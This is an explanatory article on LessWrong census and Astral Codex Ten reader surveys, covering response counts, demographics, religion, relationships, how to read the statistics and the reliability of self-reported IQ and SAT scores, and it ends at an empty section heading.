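# Surveys of the Rationalist Community: Demographics, Beliefs and Views on AI Risk

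## What are these surveys, and who has run them?

The rationalist community is a loose, mostly online group of people who try to reason better and write about it at length. Many of them also worry that advanced AI could end badly for humanity. Their main site is LessWrong, a forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. LessWrong users have surveyed one another repeatedly since that year. They call the survey a census, although it is voluntary and most people don't take it. The blogger Scott Alexander has also surveyed his own readers since 2014, and far more people respond to his surveys. Much of the statistical data on rationalists comes from these two series.

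The community is older than the forum. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a primer critical of the movement, traces it to internet forums of the early 2000s. Self-taught programmers and amateur philosophers there read psychologists' work on cognitive biases, the predictable errors people make in judgment, and thought they could train themselves to avoid these errors. Their favoured tool was Bayesian reasoning, which means treating beliefs as probabilities and updating them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky started a mailing list on superintelligent machines in 2001, and between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the community's founding texts, a long series of essays known as the Sequences. The forum's welcome message in *Open Thread Summer 2026* (2026) still points newcomers to a selection of them.

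Effective altruism (EA), a neighbouring movement whose members try to do the most good they can per unit of money or time, has its own survey. Slate Star Codex was the blog of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who first became known for writing on LessWrong. In 2021 he replaced it with Astral Codex Ten (ACX) and renamed his reader survey to match.

### Who ran them

According to *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of survey posts, Alexander posted the first call for answers in April 2009, when the forum was weeks old. He got 166 responses. Nobody ran a census in 2010. Alexander then ran one each autumn from 2011 to 2014, and each drew more than a thousand people.

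By 2016 LessWrong was in decline, and many regulars had moved to Alexander's blog, Facebook, Twitter or Tumblr. A user named Elo opened that year's survey in March and aimed it at this "diaspora", and people reposted it there. It drew 3,083 responses, which is still the record. Another user, namespace, published the results in May and followed them with a four-part analysis that ran until September.

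The next survey, which namespace opened in September 2017, got about 300 responses. LessWrong's index has no results post for it, only an October post by namespace titled "HOWTO: Screw Up The LessWrong Survey and Bring Great Shame To Your Family". The series then lapsed until June 2020, when a user named B Jacobs ran a demographics survey that got 61 responses.

One volunteer, a LessWrong user named Screwtape who helps organise rationalist meetups, runs the present series. The "2022" census went out at the end of January 2023 and received 186 responses in 28 days, 172 of them in the first week. In *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape (2023) attributed the low turnout mainly to the lost habit of an annual survey. Screwtape also suspected that being less well known than Alexander contributed, having about one-fortieth of Alexander's karma, the points that users receive from each other's votes.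 Screwtape had also chosen not to advertise outside LessWrong. The next census received 558 responses, and the one after that received 279.

LessWrong's administrators have never run the census. In 2022 they asked Screwtape to make clear that it was unofficial. A year later they put a banner for it on the front page, but it has kept the "unofficial" label. It has also included questions that the site's team wanted to ask.

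Screwtape opened the 2025 census on 7 December 2025, closed it in January 2026 and promised an analysis for the end of that month. The index listed no analysis as of June 2026, so the 2024 census, with results from March 2025, is the latest with full figures.

| Year | LessWrong census | Organiser | Slate Star Codex / ACX survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | Scott Alexander | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | Scott Alexander | – |
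| 2012 | 1,195 | Scott Alexander | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | Scott Alexander | – |
| 2014 | 1,503 | Scott Alexander | 649 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | Elo, namespace | – |
| 2017 | about 300 | namespace | about 5,500 |
| 2018 | – | – | 8,077 |
| 2019 | – | – | 8,171 |
| 2020 | 61 | B Jacobs | 8,043 |
| 2022 | 186 | Screwtape | 7,341 |
| 2023 | 558 | Screwtape | – |
| 2024 | 279 | Screwtape | 5,981 |
| 2025 | no results by June 2026 | Screwtape | 5,975 |

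In 2014, Alexander's reader survey drew fewer than half as many people as the LessWrong census he ran the same year. By 2017 it was much larger than the census, and it has remained so. Astral Codex Ten's *2022 ACX Survey Results* (2022) records 7,341 responses, its *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) 5,981, and its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) 5,975. The ACX survey is larger partly because every subscriber to the blog gets it by email, whereas LessWrong users have to come across a post. Even so, its number of respondents has fallen by about a quarter since 2019.

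The ACX survey and the LessWrong census reach groups too different for the ACX survey to serve as a larger version of the census. In the public data from the 2022 ACX survey, 14% of respondents called themselves members of the LessWrong community, 42% answered "sorta" and 44% said no. In that year's LessWrong census, 48% of respondents had also taken the ACX survey. Screwtape had expected more overlap after polling a meetup where everyone else said they belonged to LessWrong, ACX and effective altruism. For someone studying LessWrong users, the census offers a few hundred responses from that group, while the ACX survey offers several thousand from a group that only partly overlaps with it.

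### How a census works

The recent censuses have followed the same calendar. On 1 November 2024, Screwtape posted draft questions in *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024). Users spent November criticizing the wording and proposing additions. The form opened at the start of December and stayed open for 33 days. Results usually come later than planned. Screwtape aimed for late January and published in mid-March.

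Most questions carry over from the year before, which makes it possible to compare results across years. Others change each time, such as a trivia question that tests how well people know the limits of their own knowledge. Respondents complained about the length of the 2023 survey, and Screwtape cut it by about a third, to roughly a hundred questions in 2024. An experienced survey-maker has since told Screwtape that seventy is about the most one should ask, but the plan for 2025 still allowed for 95.

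Respondents can skip any question. The basic demographic questions come first, so someone with only five minutes can answer those and submit. By tradition, people who have finished leave a comment saying so, and other users reward them with karma.

In an introduction to the series, *The LessWrong Community Census*, Screwtape says its first purpose is to provide real data that people can learn from, argue over and practise their reasoning on. Its second is to learn about the user base. Screwtape has recently also begun using the survey as a yearly test of whether rationalists' reading has improved their reasoning.

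After the form closes, Screwtape cleans the answers by hand. One respondent to the 2023 census claimed to have been in the community for 2,019 years, evidently because they had typed the year they joined, and Screwtape changed the answer to 4. These corrections are sensible, but they rely on one person's judgment, and some mistakes get through. The write-up of the 2022 census reports the same voting question twice, first with 40 people saying yes and 123 saying no, and later with the numbers swapped.

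The organisers of both series publish the individual answers, except those of people who decline to share them. About a third of respondents to the 2022 census opted out of the public file. Screwtape also removed timestamps and some written answers, and merged categories of three people or fewer where they might identify someone. For the 2025 ACX survey, about 5,500 of the 5,975 respondents agreed to share, so about 8% are missing. Alexander alters the remaining answers more than Screwtape does. According to Astral Codex Ten, he rounds ages to the nearest ten years, caps incomes at $1 million, removes countries with fewer than ten respondents, and deletes some questions about sex and some about politics that could get people into trouble. A reanalysis of either public file can therefore differ from the published results even if both are correct.

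### How to read the numbers

For questions with fixed options, the results posts give a count and a percentage. The percentage is of the people who answered that question, who can be considerably fewer than those who took the survey.

Numerical answers come in a compressed format that needs some explaining. In the 2022 census Screwtape asked when the singularity would occur. The word means the point at which AI or some similar technology transforms the world beyond prediction, though each respondent applies their own reading. Screwtape reported the answers like this:

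9476.3 + 86212 (2035, 2042.5, 2060) [n=135]

The first number is the mean, or average. The second is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. The plus sign only separates the two. The numbers in round brackets are the quartiles. A quarter of the answers lie below 2035, half lie below 2042.5 (the median) and three quarters lie below 2060. The last number, n, is how many people answered the question, here 135 of the 186 who took the survey.

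Taken at face value, the mean puts the singularity more than seven thousand years away, which almost none of these people believe. Screwtape then dropped every answer that lay in the past or had more than four digits. That removed three answers out of 135, and the line became:

2059.4 + 53.2 (2035, 2043, 2060) [n=132]

Discarding three answers lowered the mean by over 7,400 years, changed the median by six months, and left the outer quartiles unchanged. Based on the means before and after, the three answers add up to about 1,007,000, so one person who typed a year around one million must account for nearly all of the drop in the mean.

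This is why the median is the safer figure in these surveys. A single joke or typing error can distort the mean if the number is large enough, but the median is the same whether the highest answer is 2100 or a million. Surveys also regularly get absurd answers. Alexander coined the name "Lizardman's constant" for the few percent of people who will tell a pollster almost anything, after a poll in which 4% of Americans agreed that lizard people run the world.

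The median can hide disagreement. If half the respondents put the chance of an event at 5% and the other half at 95%, any figure in the middle represents nobody's view. The quartiles would show the split, because they would be 5% and 95%, so they are worth checking whenever a question is likely to divide respondents.

### The gap between 2016 and 2022

The table shows a gap in large censuses between spring 2016, which drew 3,083 responses, and December 2023. No census in between reached 500 people, and the two attempts between 2016 and Screwtape's revival drew about 360 responses combined. Respondents after the gap are older than those before it and expect the singularity much sooner, but the census data don't show when either change happened or whether it was gradual.

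No census of any size has published results on what LessWrong users thought about AI between the spring of 2016 and February 2023. The 2020 survey was about demographics, and the "2022" census actually ran in February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A shift in views that people attribute to ChatGPT may therefore have happened years earlier.

It is also unclear how much people changed their minds between surveys. Only a quarter of respondents to the 2022 census said they had taken an earlier one, and the organisers do not track individuals from year to year. The average could therefore change because existing members revised their views, because newcomers arrived with different ones, or because people who disagreed left. When one survey has 186 respondents and another has 3,083, the change could also come from which few people happened to see the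 post.

By the time of the 2023 census, Screwtape could get the data for only about half of the earlier surveys. The surviving 2016 file identifies its twelve probability questions only by number, so Screwtape had to assume they were in the same order as in previous years. For surveys up to and including 2016, the results posts that the organisers wrote at the time are a better source than the surviving data files.

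The ACX series covers part of the gap, with surveys of thousands of readers in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020. For questions that Alexander repeated, the results can show when his readers' opinions changed. Assuming that opinions on LessWrong changed at the same time is a guess, because many of his readers say they do not belong to LessWrong.

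## Who are the respondents?

The people who answer the LessWrong census are mostly white men in their twenties and thirties who don't believe in God. This was true of Scott Alexander's first survey in 2009 and still true in December 2024, but the proportions have shifted, some of them by a lot.

| | 2009 | 2011–12 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 and 1,195 | 186 | 558 | 279 |
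| Median age | 25 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 31 |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 30.1 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| Male | 96.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 93.6% | 86.6% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Atheist and not spiritual | 81.7% | 74.3% | 70.5% | 67.1% | 64.4% |
| Consequentialist | 73.4% | 62.4% | 61.7% | 63.9% | 61.8% |

In the 2011–12 column, the religion figures come from the 2012 census and all other figures come from the 2011 census. In the two latest censuses, "male" means assigned male at birth.

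### Age and turnover

The respondents' mean age was about 27 in every census from 2009 to 2014, and had only risen to 28 by 2016. Screwtape compares this to a college campus, where the average age stays the same because new students replace the ones who leave.

The median age of LessWrong survey respondents rose from 25 in late 2011 to 31 in December 2024, a little under half a year per calendar year. If the same people had answered throughout, it would have risen by thirteen years, to 38.

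Departures alone can't explain the difference. Half of the 2024 respondents were 31 or younger, so they were 18 or younger in 2011, when only about a quarter of respondents were 21 or under. Most of the younger half must have arrived later. This is consistent with how long respondents said they had been in the community. The median was five years in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and only 22% of the 2024 respondents had been around for more than ten years.

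The median age has risen faster recently, from 28 in February 2023 to 29 that December and 31 a year later. A fixed group of people would have aged less than two years in that time, so the mix of respondents must have changed. Screwtape publicised the 2024 census less, and the share of respondents who had taken an earlier one rose from 31% to 52%, while the share of students fell from 26% to 19%. The 2024 post seems to have reached more regulars and fewer occasional visitors. If so, part of the rise from 29 to 31 came from the change in publicity, not from a change in the LessWrong community. Some of it may also be chance, since the samples were a few hundred people.

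Screwtape tried to see the turnover directly by following age groups from one census to the next. If an unusually large number of 21-year-olds answer one year, and the same people stay, there should be an unusually large number of 22-year-olds the next year. The 2011 and 2012 censuses seemed to show this pattern, with bumps at ages 21 and 23 in 2011 and at 22 and 24 in 2012. But Screwtape couldn't reliably trace any such bump through the later data, and spent hours trying to capture the visual pattern mathematically without getting a result.

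This isn't very surprising, because a census of 186 people spread over some fifty possible ages has only a handful of people at most ages, and a few extra 26-year-olds will look like a bump whether or not they are the same people who were counted as 25-year-olds the year before. The method was most likely to work on the four large consecutive censuses from 2011 to 2014, but any group found in them would have to be identified again after the gap between 2016 and 2022, in much smaller samples.

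The same approach worked slightly better with years spent in the community. In 2012 many people said they had been around for five years, and in the 2022 census there was a cluster at sixteen, where Screwtape had expected fifteen. This is possibly because the "2022" census opened in January 2023, so someone who joined in 2007 and subtracted that from the current year would get 5 in the 2012 census and 16 in the later one. Other clusters are not cohorts. Screwtape attributes one at ten years to rounding, and another has stayed at two years for three censuses in a row, whereas a cohort's number of years would have increased each time.

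### Sex, gender and race

Five of the 166 respondents in 2009 (3%) were women. In a comment under Alexander's *Survey Results* (2009), one woman wrote that she had known she was in a minority but hadn't realised it was that tiny. The share rose to 8.4% in 2011 and 10.1% in 2012, and has changed little since. People assigned female at birth made up 10.7% of respondents in 2023 and 8.4% in 2024. The 2024 figure represents only 23 people, so the drop could easily be chance.

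Counting by gender gives a somewhat different picture, because an unusually large share of the women are transgender. By this count, women made up 15.5% of respondents in 2023 and 11.7% in 2024. Trans women were 5.9% of all respondents in 2023 and 5.1% in 2024, when they accounted for 14 of the 32 women (44%). Trans men were rare, with three in 2023 and two in 2024. Another 5.4% of respondents in 2023 and 3.7% in 2024 described themselves as non-binary.

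It is hard to tell whether the share of trans respondents has grown since the early years. In 2011, seven people (0.6%) chose "transsexual", but Alexander had offered it as an alternative to "male" and "female" in a single question, so a trans woman who chose "female" was counted only as female.

The share of white respondents has fallen steadily, from 94% to 78%. The modern form lists Hispanic whites separately, but including them raises the 2024 figure only to about 82%. Asian respondents account for part of the change. The share of respondents with an East Asian background rose from 2.8% in 2011 to 4.8% in 2024, and the share with an Indian background rose from 2.4% to 3.7%. Very few respondents have been Black, with one in 2009 and four each in 2011, 2023 and 2024, although the 2024 survey was a quarter the size of the 2011 one. Screwtape thinks the overall mix looks vaguely like that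 of a computer science doctoral programme, which makes sense given that more than half of the respondents work or study in computing.

### Country and education

About half of the respondents live in the United States: 51.1% in 2022, 49.6% in 2023 and 49.3% in 2024. Alexander didn't ask about country in 2011. In 2024 the next largest groups were from the United Kingdom (6.9%), Canada (6.6%), Germany (5.8%) and France (4.4%). English is the main language of 71%, so nearly three in ten answered a long and sometimes finely worded questionnaire in a second language. Respondents from India made up 2% in 2023 and 1% in 2024, a small share given how many English-speaking programmers live there.

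Seven in ten respondents to the 2024 census had at least a bachelor's degree. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 39%, a master's for 19%, a PhD for 9% and a professional degree, in a field such as law or medicine, for 4%. These proportions have been about the same since 2022. They understate how educated the group will end up, because many respondents are still studying. In 2023, 29% said they hadn't finished their formal education and another 12% weren't sure.

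One trap awaits anyone who goes back to the 2011 data, where a remarkable number of people seem to have no qualifications at all. Alexander hadn't included high school among the options. He added it the next year and the anomaly vanished. (Respondents also report their IQs and test scores, which are high enough to need a discussion of their own.)

### Relationships

Rationalists have a reputation for polyamory, the practice of having several romantic relationships at once with everyone's knowledge. The census partly supports this. In 2024, 20.4% said they preferred polyamory, 55.1% preferred monogamy and 24.5% were uncertain or had no preference. The share who preferred polyamory was 16.1% in 2022 and 16.8% in 2023.

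Far fewer respondents have multiple partners than would prefer to. In the 2024 census, only 15 people, under 6% of those who answered, had more than one partner, while 43% had none. The typical LessWrong user is single or in a couple, and a modest majority are monogamous.

Between 2009 and 2024, the share of respondents who were single fell from 58% to 45%, and the share who were married rose from 18% to 27%. One would expect this, since the median age rose by six years. In 2024, 83% had no children, and only a third said they planned to have any, or any more. About 70% described themselves as heterosexual and 18% as bisexual. About 9% had at some point been in a relationship with someone they met through the community.

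### Religion and ethics

"Atheist and not spiritual" has been the most common answer on religion in every census that offers it, but its share has dropped from 82% to 64%. A slow return to faith may explain a small part of this drop. The share of respondents who believe in a god of some kind, including deists and pantheists, rose from 7% in 2009 and 2012 to 9% in 2022 and 2023 and 11% in 2024.

Most of the recent movement is between two kinds of atheist, though. The share calling themselves "atheist but spiritual" rose from 5.5% in 2022 to 10.4% in 2023 and 13.5% in 2024. The two kinds combined fell from 85% of respondents in 2009 to 83% in 2012 and 76% in 2022, then rose slightly to 77% in 2023 and 78% in 2024.

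The organisers also ask respondents how probable they think it is that there is a God, defined in 2011 as a supernatural, intelligent being who created the universe. The median answer was 0 in 2009 and 2011, and has been 1% in each census since 2022. The upper quartile has risen much more. It was 1% in 2011, 10% in 2022, 5% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The typical respondent is about as sure as ever that there is no God, but a larger minority now takes the idea seriously.

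Most respondents grew up in religious families and later left religion. In 2024, 63% described their families as committed or lukewarm theists, but only 9% described themselves that way. Roughly 36% had a Protestant family background, 29% a Catholic one and 9% a Jewish one. When Screwtape asked religious respondents for their denomination and asked atheists to skip the question, two thirds of the answers were "Not religious, but I wanted to click a button".

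Respondents' ethical views have barely changed since 2011. In every census in the table from that year on, between 61% and 64% have leaned towards consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong according to its results. The main alternatives are virtue ethics, which starts from good character (14.6% in 2024), and deontology, which starts from duties and rules (7.9%). Consequentialism's share was higher in 2009, at 73%, probably because the form didn't offer virtue ethics as an option. Five people wrote it in and complained, and when Alexander listed it in 2011, 14% chose it.

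Philosophers are much more divided over ethical theories than LessWrong respondents are. In the PhilPapers survey, 931 people, mostly philosophy professors and graduate students, answered a similar question. About 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 26% towards deontology and 18% towards virtue ethics, and the rest gave some other answer. Yudkowsky's essays argue for a broadly consequentialist outlook, but the census can't show whether they persuade readers of it or attract readers who already hold it.

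### How they found the site

The largest single source of LessWrong users has been *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments under the pen name Less Wrong. Its Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. In 2011, while Yudkowsky was still writing it, 18% of respondents said it had brought them to the site. Blogs had brought 24%, and 28% had been there from the start, having come over from Overcoming Bias, the blog where the Sequences first appeared.

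| Route to LessWrong | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 28.8% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten | 9.0% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| A friend | 13.6% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| Another blog | 9.0% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| A search engine | 16.4% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| There from the start | 10.2% | 7.8% | 7.7% |

The novel's lead might be left over from the years when it was new. To check this in 2023, Screwtape excluded everyone who had been in the community for more than five years. The novel still came first, with 21.5%, but Alexander's blogs were close behind with 18.5%. In 2024, Screwtape looked only at people who had been in the community for a year or less. Among them, 21.4% had come through Alexander's blogs and 19.0% through the novel.

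The evidence is thin for Screwtape's suggestion that the era of the novel might be coming to an end. Those percentages represent nine and eight people, so a single respondent decided the order. The published breakdown also adds up to 42 people, yet only 26 respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they had been in the community for a year or less, so the filter may have let in some who had been there longer. The drop in the novel's overall share, from 28.5% to 21.9%, is based on more answers and supports the suggestion. It seems safe to say that the two routes are now about equally important for new people, and that the novel, which Yudkowsky had finished ten years earlier, was still bringing in nearly a fifth of them.

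Far fewer respondents choose other rationalist fiction than the Harry Potter story, about 1% when the form has included it as an option. Screwtape guesses that the Harry Potter story reached a kind of reader whom blog posts on an economics professor's site never would have, and that it has by now reached most readers of that kind.

### How ACX readers compare

Alexander ran his 2025 reader survey within weeks of the 2024 census, so the two are easy to compare. Screwtape's *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025) compares Alexander's readers with the American public, using a long-running survey of randomly sampled US adults.

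| | LessWrong 2024 | ACX 2025 | US public 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 32.0 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Male | 91.6% | 87.8% | 44.6% |
| White | 77.9% | 86.8% | 70.3% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 70% | 88% | 36% |
| Not religious | 89% | 77% | 27% |
| Married | 27% | 44% | 41% |

The ACX respondents are nearly as male as LessWrong's, but they are older, whiter and better educated. About one in five holds some theistic belief, compared with one in nine on LessWrong. Age probably explains much of the gaps in education and marriage, since people in their late thirties have had more time to earn degrees and marry, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap in race. About three quarters of the ACX respondents live in the main English-speaking countries, compared with just over two thirds on LessWrong.

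Screwtape gives the median age of Astral Codex Ten (ACX) readers as 40, but the public ACX file rounds ages to the nearest ten years, so the true median could be anywhere from about 35 to 45. The mean is the better figure to use because rounding affects it less.

The figures for the public need some care too. Screwtape was surprised to find that 55% of the public sample were women. American adults are about 51% female, so these are probably raw answers that haven't been weighted to match the population. The white category for the public also includes Hispanic people who chose it, while the other two columns exclude them. Screwtape relied heavily on an AI model to write the code for the comparison and told readers to be suspicious of it. None of this could explain gaps as large as those in sex or religion, but differences of a few points are too small to rely on.

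The marriage figures puzzled Screwtape most. ACX readers are about as likely as the general public to be married (44% against 41%) and about as likely to be single (33% against 32% who have never married). Screwtape concluded that either the data processing had gone wrong or readers are about as successful in relationships as other people. But the two groups differ considerably in age. Another 27% of the public are divorced, widowed or separated, and Alexander's form doesn't offer those options, so a divorced reader has to answer "single" or "in a relationship". A fair comparison would match readers with Americans of the same age and sex, which isn't possible using only the totals.

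### The "median LessWronger"

Screwtape ended the 2024 results with a description of the median LessWronger, a 32-year-old white man from the United States who is monogamous, straight and not looking for a partner. He works with computers, grew up Christian and is now an atheist. He has been in the community for about six years and considers himself at least loosely part of both effective altruism and the ACX readership.

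"Median" is a loose word here. Country and religion have no middle value, so the portrait uses the most common answer for each, though "American" is not quite a majority. Its figures for age and time in the community are closer to the means than to the medians, which were 31 and five years.

Screwtape looked through the data for someone who matched the portrait perfectly and found nobody. Each added trait shrinks the pool of possible matches. About 81% of respondents were men, 78% were white and 49% lived in the United States. If those traits were independent, only 31% of respondents would have all three. On the same assumption, adding a preference for monogamy would reduce the figure to 17%, and adding heterosexuality would reduce it to 12%. Including the relationship goals, the job, the Christian family, the atheism and the two neighbouring communities would leave about 1%, or three people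 out of 279.

The portrait also gives an exact age. Half of the respondents were aged 25 to 37, or about 4% for each year of age, and 4% of three people is about 0.1. The traits aren't really independent, so the true expected number of matches could be a few times higher or lower, but we should still expect no respondent to match the whole portrait.

Screwtape knows this, and compares the portrait to the "personas" that software companies invent to keep a typical customer in mind. An organiser planning a meetup can reasonably expect several people who resemble the portrait in most respects. But it describes individual members poorly, because nearly everyone in the community differs from it in some way, and half of them differ by living outside the United States.

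## Can the reported IQ and test scores be believed?

The average IQ among LessWrong census respondents who report one has been between 135 and 140 in almost every survey. Test publishers scale IQ so that the general population averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, roughly one person in 100 reaches 135 and one in 260 reaches 140. The median reported IQ has also been 135 or more, so at least half of those who answer place themselves in the top 1%.

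| Census | Mean IQ | Median IQ | Respondents who gave an IQ | Mean SAT out of 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 138.7 | 138 | 382 of 1,195 (32%) | 1485.8 |
| 2013 | 138.2 | 138 | 506 of 1,636 (31%) | 1474 |
| 2014 | 138.3 | 139 | 472 of 1,503 (31%) | 1470.7 |
| 2023 | 135.4 | 135 | 137 of 558 (25%) | 1498.5 |
| 2024 | 137.4 | 135 | 66 of 279 (24%) | 1493.4 |

The SAT is a test American students take before college. The ACT is the main alternative and is scored out of 36. Respondents' average ACT scores have stayed around 33.

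The earliest figures were even higher, at 146 in 2009 and 140 in 2011. One LessWrong user took the drop as a sign that the site was in decline and calculated that it had lost 52% of its "giftedness". Another replied that an implausible number had become less implausible, which should be good news. The second interpretation seems better, since only about one person in 900 has an IQ of 146 or higher.

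### Reasons for doubt

Most respondents skip the IQ question (three out of four did in 2024), and people who know they scored well have more reason to answer it. In 2012 a LessWrong reader calculated that if everyone who skipped the question had an IQ of exactly 100, the average for all respondents would be 112. The same calculation gives 109 for 2024. That assumption is far too pessimistic for a group in which seven in ten have a degree, but it shows how little the answers alone can establish about respondents as a whole.

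Another reader tested the suspicion on the 2012 data by comparing the admission scores of people who gave an IQ with those of people who didn't. Those who gave an IQ averaged 32.7 on the ACT and 1476 on the SAT, while those who didn't averaged 32.5 and 1490. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is decent evidence that skipping the IQ question does little to bias the reported IQs, although the comparison leaves out anyone who also skipped the admission scores.

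Many of the scores are also old. The median age at testing was 18 in both recent censuses, and a quarter of those who answered had taken their test by age 13 in the 2023 census and by 11 and a half in the 2024 census. A child's IQ compares the child with others of the same age, so an early developer can get a score they won't match as an adult. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a writer who is apparently Alexander guesses that the norms for gifted children make their scores look very high next to adult ones, but adds that they haven't studied the subject.

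People who have taken several tests can also choose which result to report, and one commenter on Astral Codex Ten described taking four and averaging only the three best. Someone who honestly reports their highest score will still overstate their IQ, because that score is usually one where they got lucky. If a test's random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of two attempts will be about 3 points too high on average, and the best of four about 5. Some answers also look like approximations rather than remembered scores. Among the 2012 respondents without karma, ten reported an IQ of exactly 150, one reported 149 and two reported 151.

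Free online tests are another likely source of inflated scores. Lying is harder to assess. LessWrong readers argued about whether anyone would bother to lie, given that one person's answer barely moves the average. One noted that 165 people without karma reported a mean IQ of 138.4 and 181 people with karma reported 138.3. One might expect a difference if people were lying to impress the forum, but both groups could have exaggerated equally.

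### Alexander's checks

Alexander began asking for admission scores in 2012, after readers had dismissed the IQ figures two surveys running. He expected people to find these harder to get wrong. He also invited them to take a free online test, iqtest.dk, which uses visual pattern puzzles. In *2012 Survey Results* he converted everything to the IQ scale:

| Measure in 2012 | Average, as IQ |
|---|---|
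| Self-reported IQ | 139 |
| SAT | 144 |
| ACT | 143 |
| iqtest.dk | 126 |

Alexander trusted iqtest.dk least because it was a random internet test, people had complained that it behaved oddly, and its scores did not correlate significantly with SAT scores. He argued that since even this test gave an average of 125 to 130, the true average was probably in the 130s.

That puts too little weight on the 126. It was the only one of the four numbers that came from a test people took for the survey, so it didn't depend on anyone's memory of a past success. But it has faults too. Among the 121 people in the public file with both an iqtest.dk score and a self-reported IQ, the correlation between the two was only 0.2, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. The iqtest.dk scores also included a 3 and an 18, which are surely typing errors. If those two people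 were among the 121, their scores alone could have made the correlation much lower.

In the 2013 census, self-reported IQ and SAT scores correlated at 0.37 among the 173 people who gave both. Researchers find a correlation of about 0.8 in the general population, but correlations shrink when nearly everyone in a group scores high. Even respondents' SAT and ACT scores correlated at only 0.54 that year and, according to *2014 Survey Results*, at 0.48 the following year. The reported IQs therefore give some indication of who scored higher than whom. They could still all be too high, because adding 15 points to everyone's IQ would not change the correlation.

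Finally, Alexander checked whether unreliable tests could explain the high scores. In 2013 he asked people which test they had taken and kept only those who had taken a reputable one after the age of 15. He accepted named scientific tests, tests given by a school, hospital or psychologist, and supervised exams by Mensa, the high-IQ society. The 101 people who qualified averaged 139, or 138 without the Mensa results. He concluded that the figures had survived every challenge and that people should presume them accurate.

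The average hardly moved when he excluded childhood and online tests, so those tests probably don't account for most of the inflation. But the remaining respondents were still reporting their scores from memory, and they had still chosen to answer.

### The wrong conversion table

The SAT check had a worse problem, because Alexander's conversion table was for the test from before the mid-1990s, when its publisher changed the scoring and high scores became much more common. By one reader's account, a perfect 1600 went from about one in 4,000 test-takers to about one in 300. With modern percentiles, the 2012 average SAT score corresponds to an IQ of about 128, rather than the 144 Alexander found. Readers pointed this out, but he cited the 2012 match as confirmation again in the 2013 results.

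The old table does fit the older respondents. In the 2013 data, 81 people aged 36 or over, most of whom must have taken the old test, averaged 1437, which the table converts to an IQ of about 140. For the SAT scored out of 2400, the 2013 average was 2207, around the 98th or 99th percentile depending on the year, which corresponds to an IQ of 131 or 135.

Alexander eventually accepted the criticism and revisited the 2014 data in *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). Using a newer table by Sebastian Jensen, he lowered the IQ estimate based on LessWrong's SAT scores from 140 to 132. He gave the average SAT score as 1446, but had originally published 1471, so the estimate should perhaps be slightly higher.

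### What happens when someone tests the people who report

The new analysis relied mainly on a 2023 survey by Spencer Greenberg's organisation Clearer Thinking, which asked about 3,700 people for their past IQ and SAT scores and gave them a set of cognitive tests. Nobody knew what an average American would score on these tests, so Greenberg estimated it from education. His sample was somewhat better educated than the country as a whole, and he calculated that its average IQ should therefore be 110. On this scale, the half of the sample who were paid online workers averaged 100, as one would hope for a fairly ordinary group, and the half recruited through social media averaged 120.

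People who reported a past IQ score gave an average of 131, but the same people averaged 114 on Greenberg's tests. They tested only 4 points above the whole sample, so most of the gap between the reported average and the sample's tested average came from reported scores being 17 points too high. People who reported higher scores did tend to test higher, with a correlation of 0.54, but there was no correlation among those who reported more than 140 (−0.02).

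SAT scores had a similar problem. People who remembered their scores had an average tested IQ of 116, while those who had taken the SAT but forgotten their scores averaged 104. Even with the corrected table, the remembered scores implied an average IQ of 124, 8 points above that group's tested average.

Subtracting 17 points from the LessWrong figures would give 118 for 2023 and 120 for 2024, but this is probably too large a correction. Alexander blames unreliable internet tests for most of the gap in the Clearer Thinking sample, whereas about 150 LessWrong respondents in 2014 named respected tests and averaged 140, slightly more than everyone else. For this group, he blames the tests' unreliability at high scores. Few people score above 135, so test-makers have little data to calibrate with, and he thinks any higher result, even from a respected test, should count as 135. Applying that rule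 to the quartiles of the 2024 census would lower the mean from 137 to roughly 132. The rule is crude, since some of these people presumably are above 135.

Alexander's final guess for LessWrong's IQ in 2014 was 128, a level that about one person in 30 reaches. He placed it between the SAT estimate and an estimate from education, which he admitted he had only eyeballed. Education is an awkward guide to IQ because using it underestimates clever people who dropped out and can't separate people who already have the highest degree.

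### Converting the 2023 SAT average

The same method converts the 2023 mean of 1498.5 to an IQ of about 131. On recent versions of the test, a score of about 1500 is higher than roughly 98% of test-takers' scores. The 98th percentile of a bell curve is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, or about 31 IQ points (2.05 × 15).

However, the SAT tests only verbal and mathematical ability, and its correlation with IQ is about 0.8 to 0.85. People with very high SAT scores will therefore, on average, be somewhat less exceptional on an IQ test. Multiplying the 31 points by 0.8 or 0.85 gives 25 or 26, which implies an IQ of about 125, whereas the old table would have given at least 144.

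This calculation assumes that people remembered their scores correctly, that they all took a recent version of the test, and that the average test-taker has an IQ of 100. The true average is probably higher, because many people who don't plan to go to college never take the SAT. If that average is 105, the estimate rises to about 130.

The multiplication is open to dispute. It would be right for a group selected by SAT score, but people don't join LessWrong that way. If the site attracts people who are clever in general, their SAT scores and IQs should be closer together, and the reduction should be smaller. On the other hand, only 131 of the 558 respondents gave a score out of 1600, and the Clearer Thinking results suggest that people who remember their scores are unusually good at tests. About half of the respondents live outside the United States, and most of those people probably never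 took the SAT.

### A defensible range

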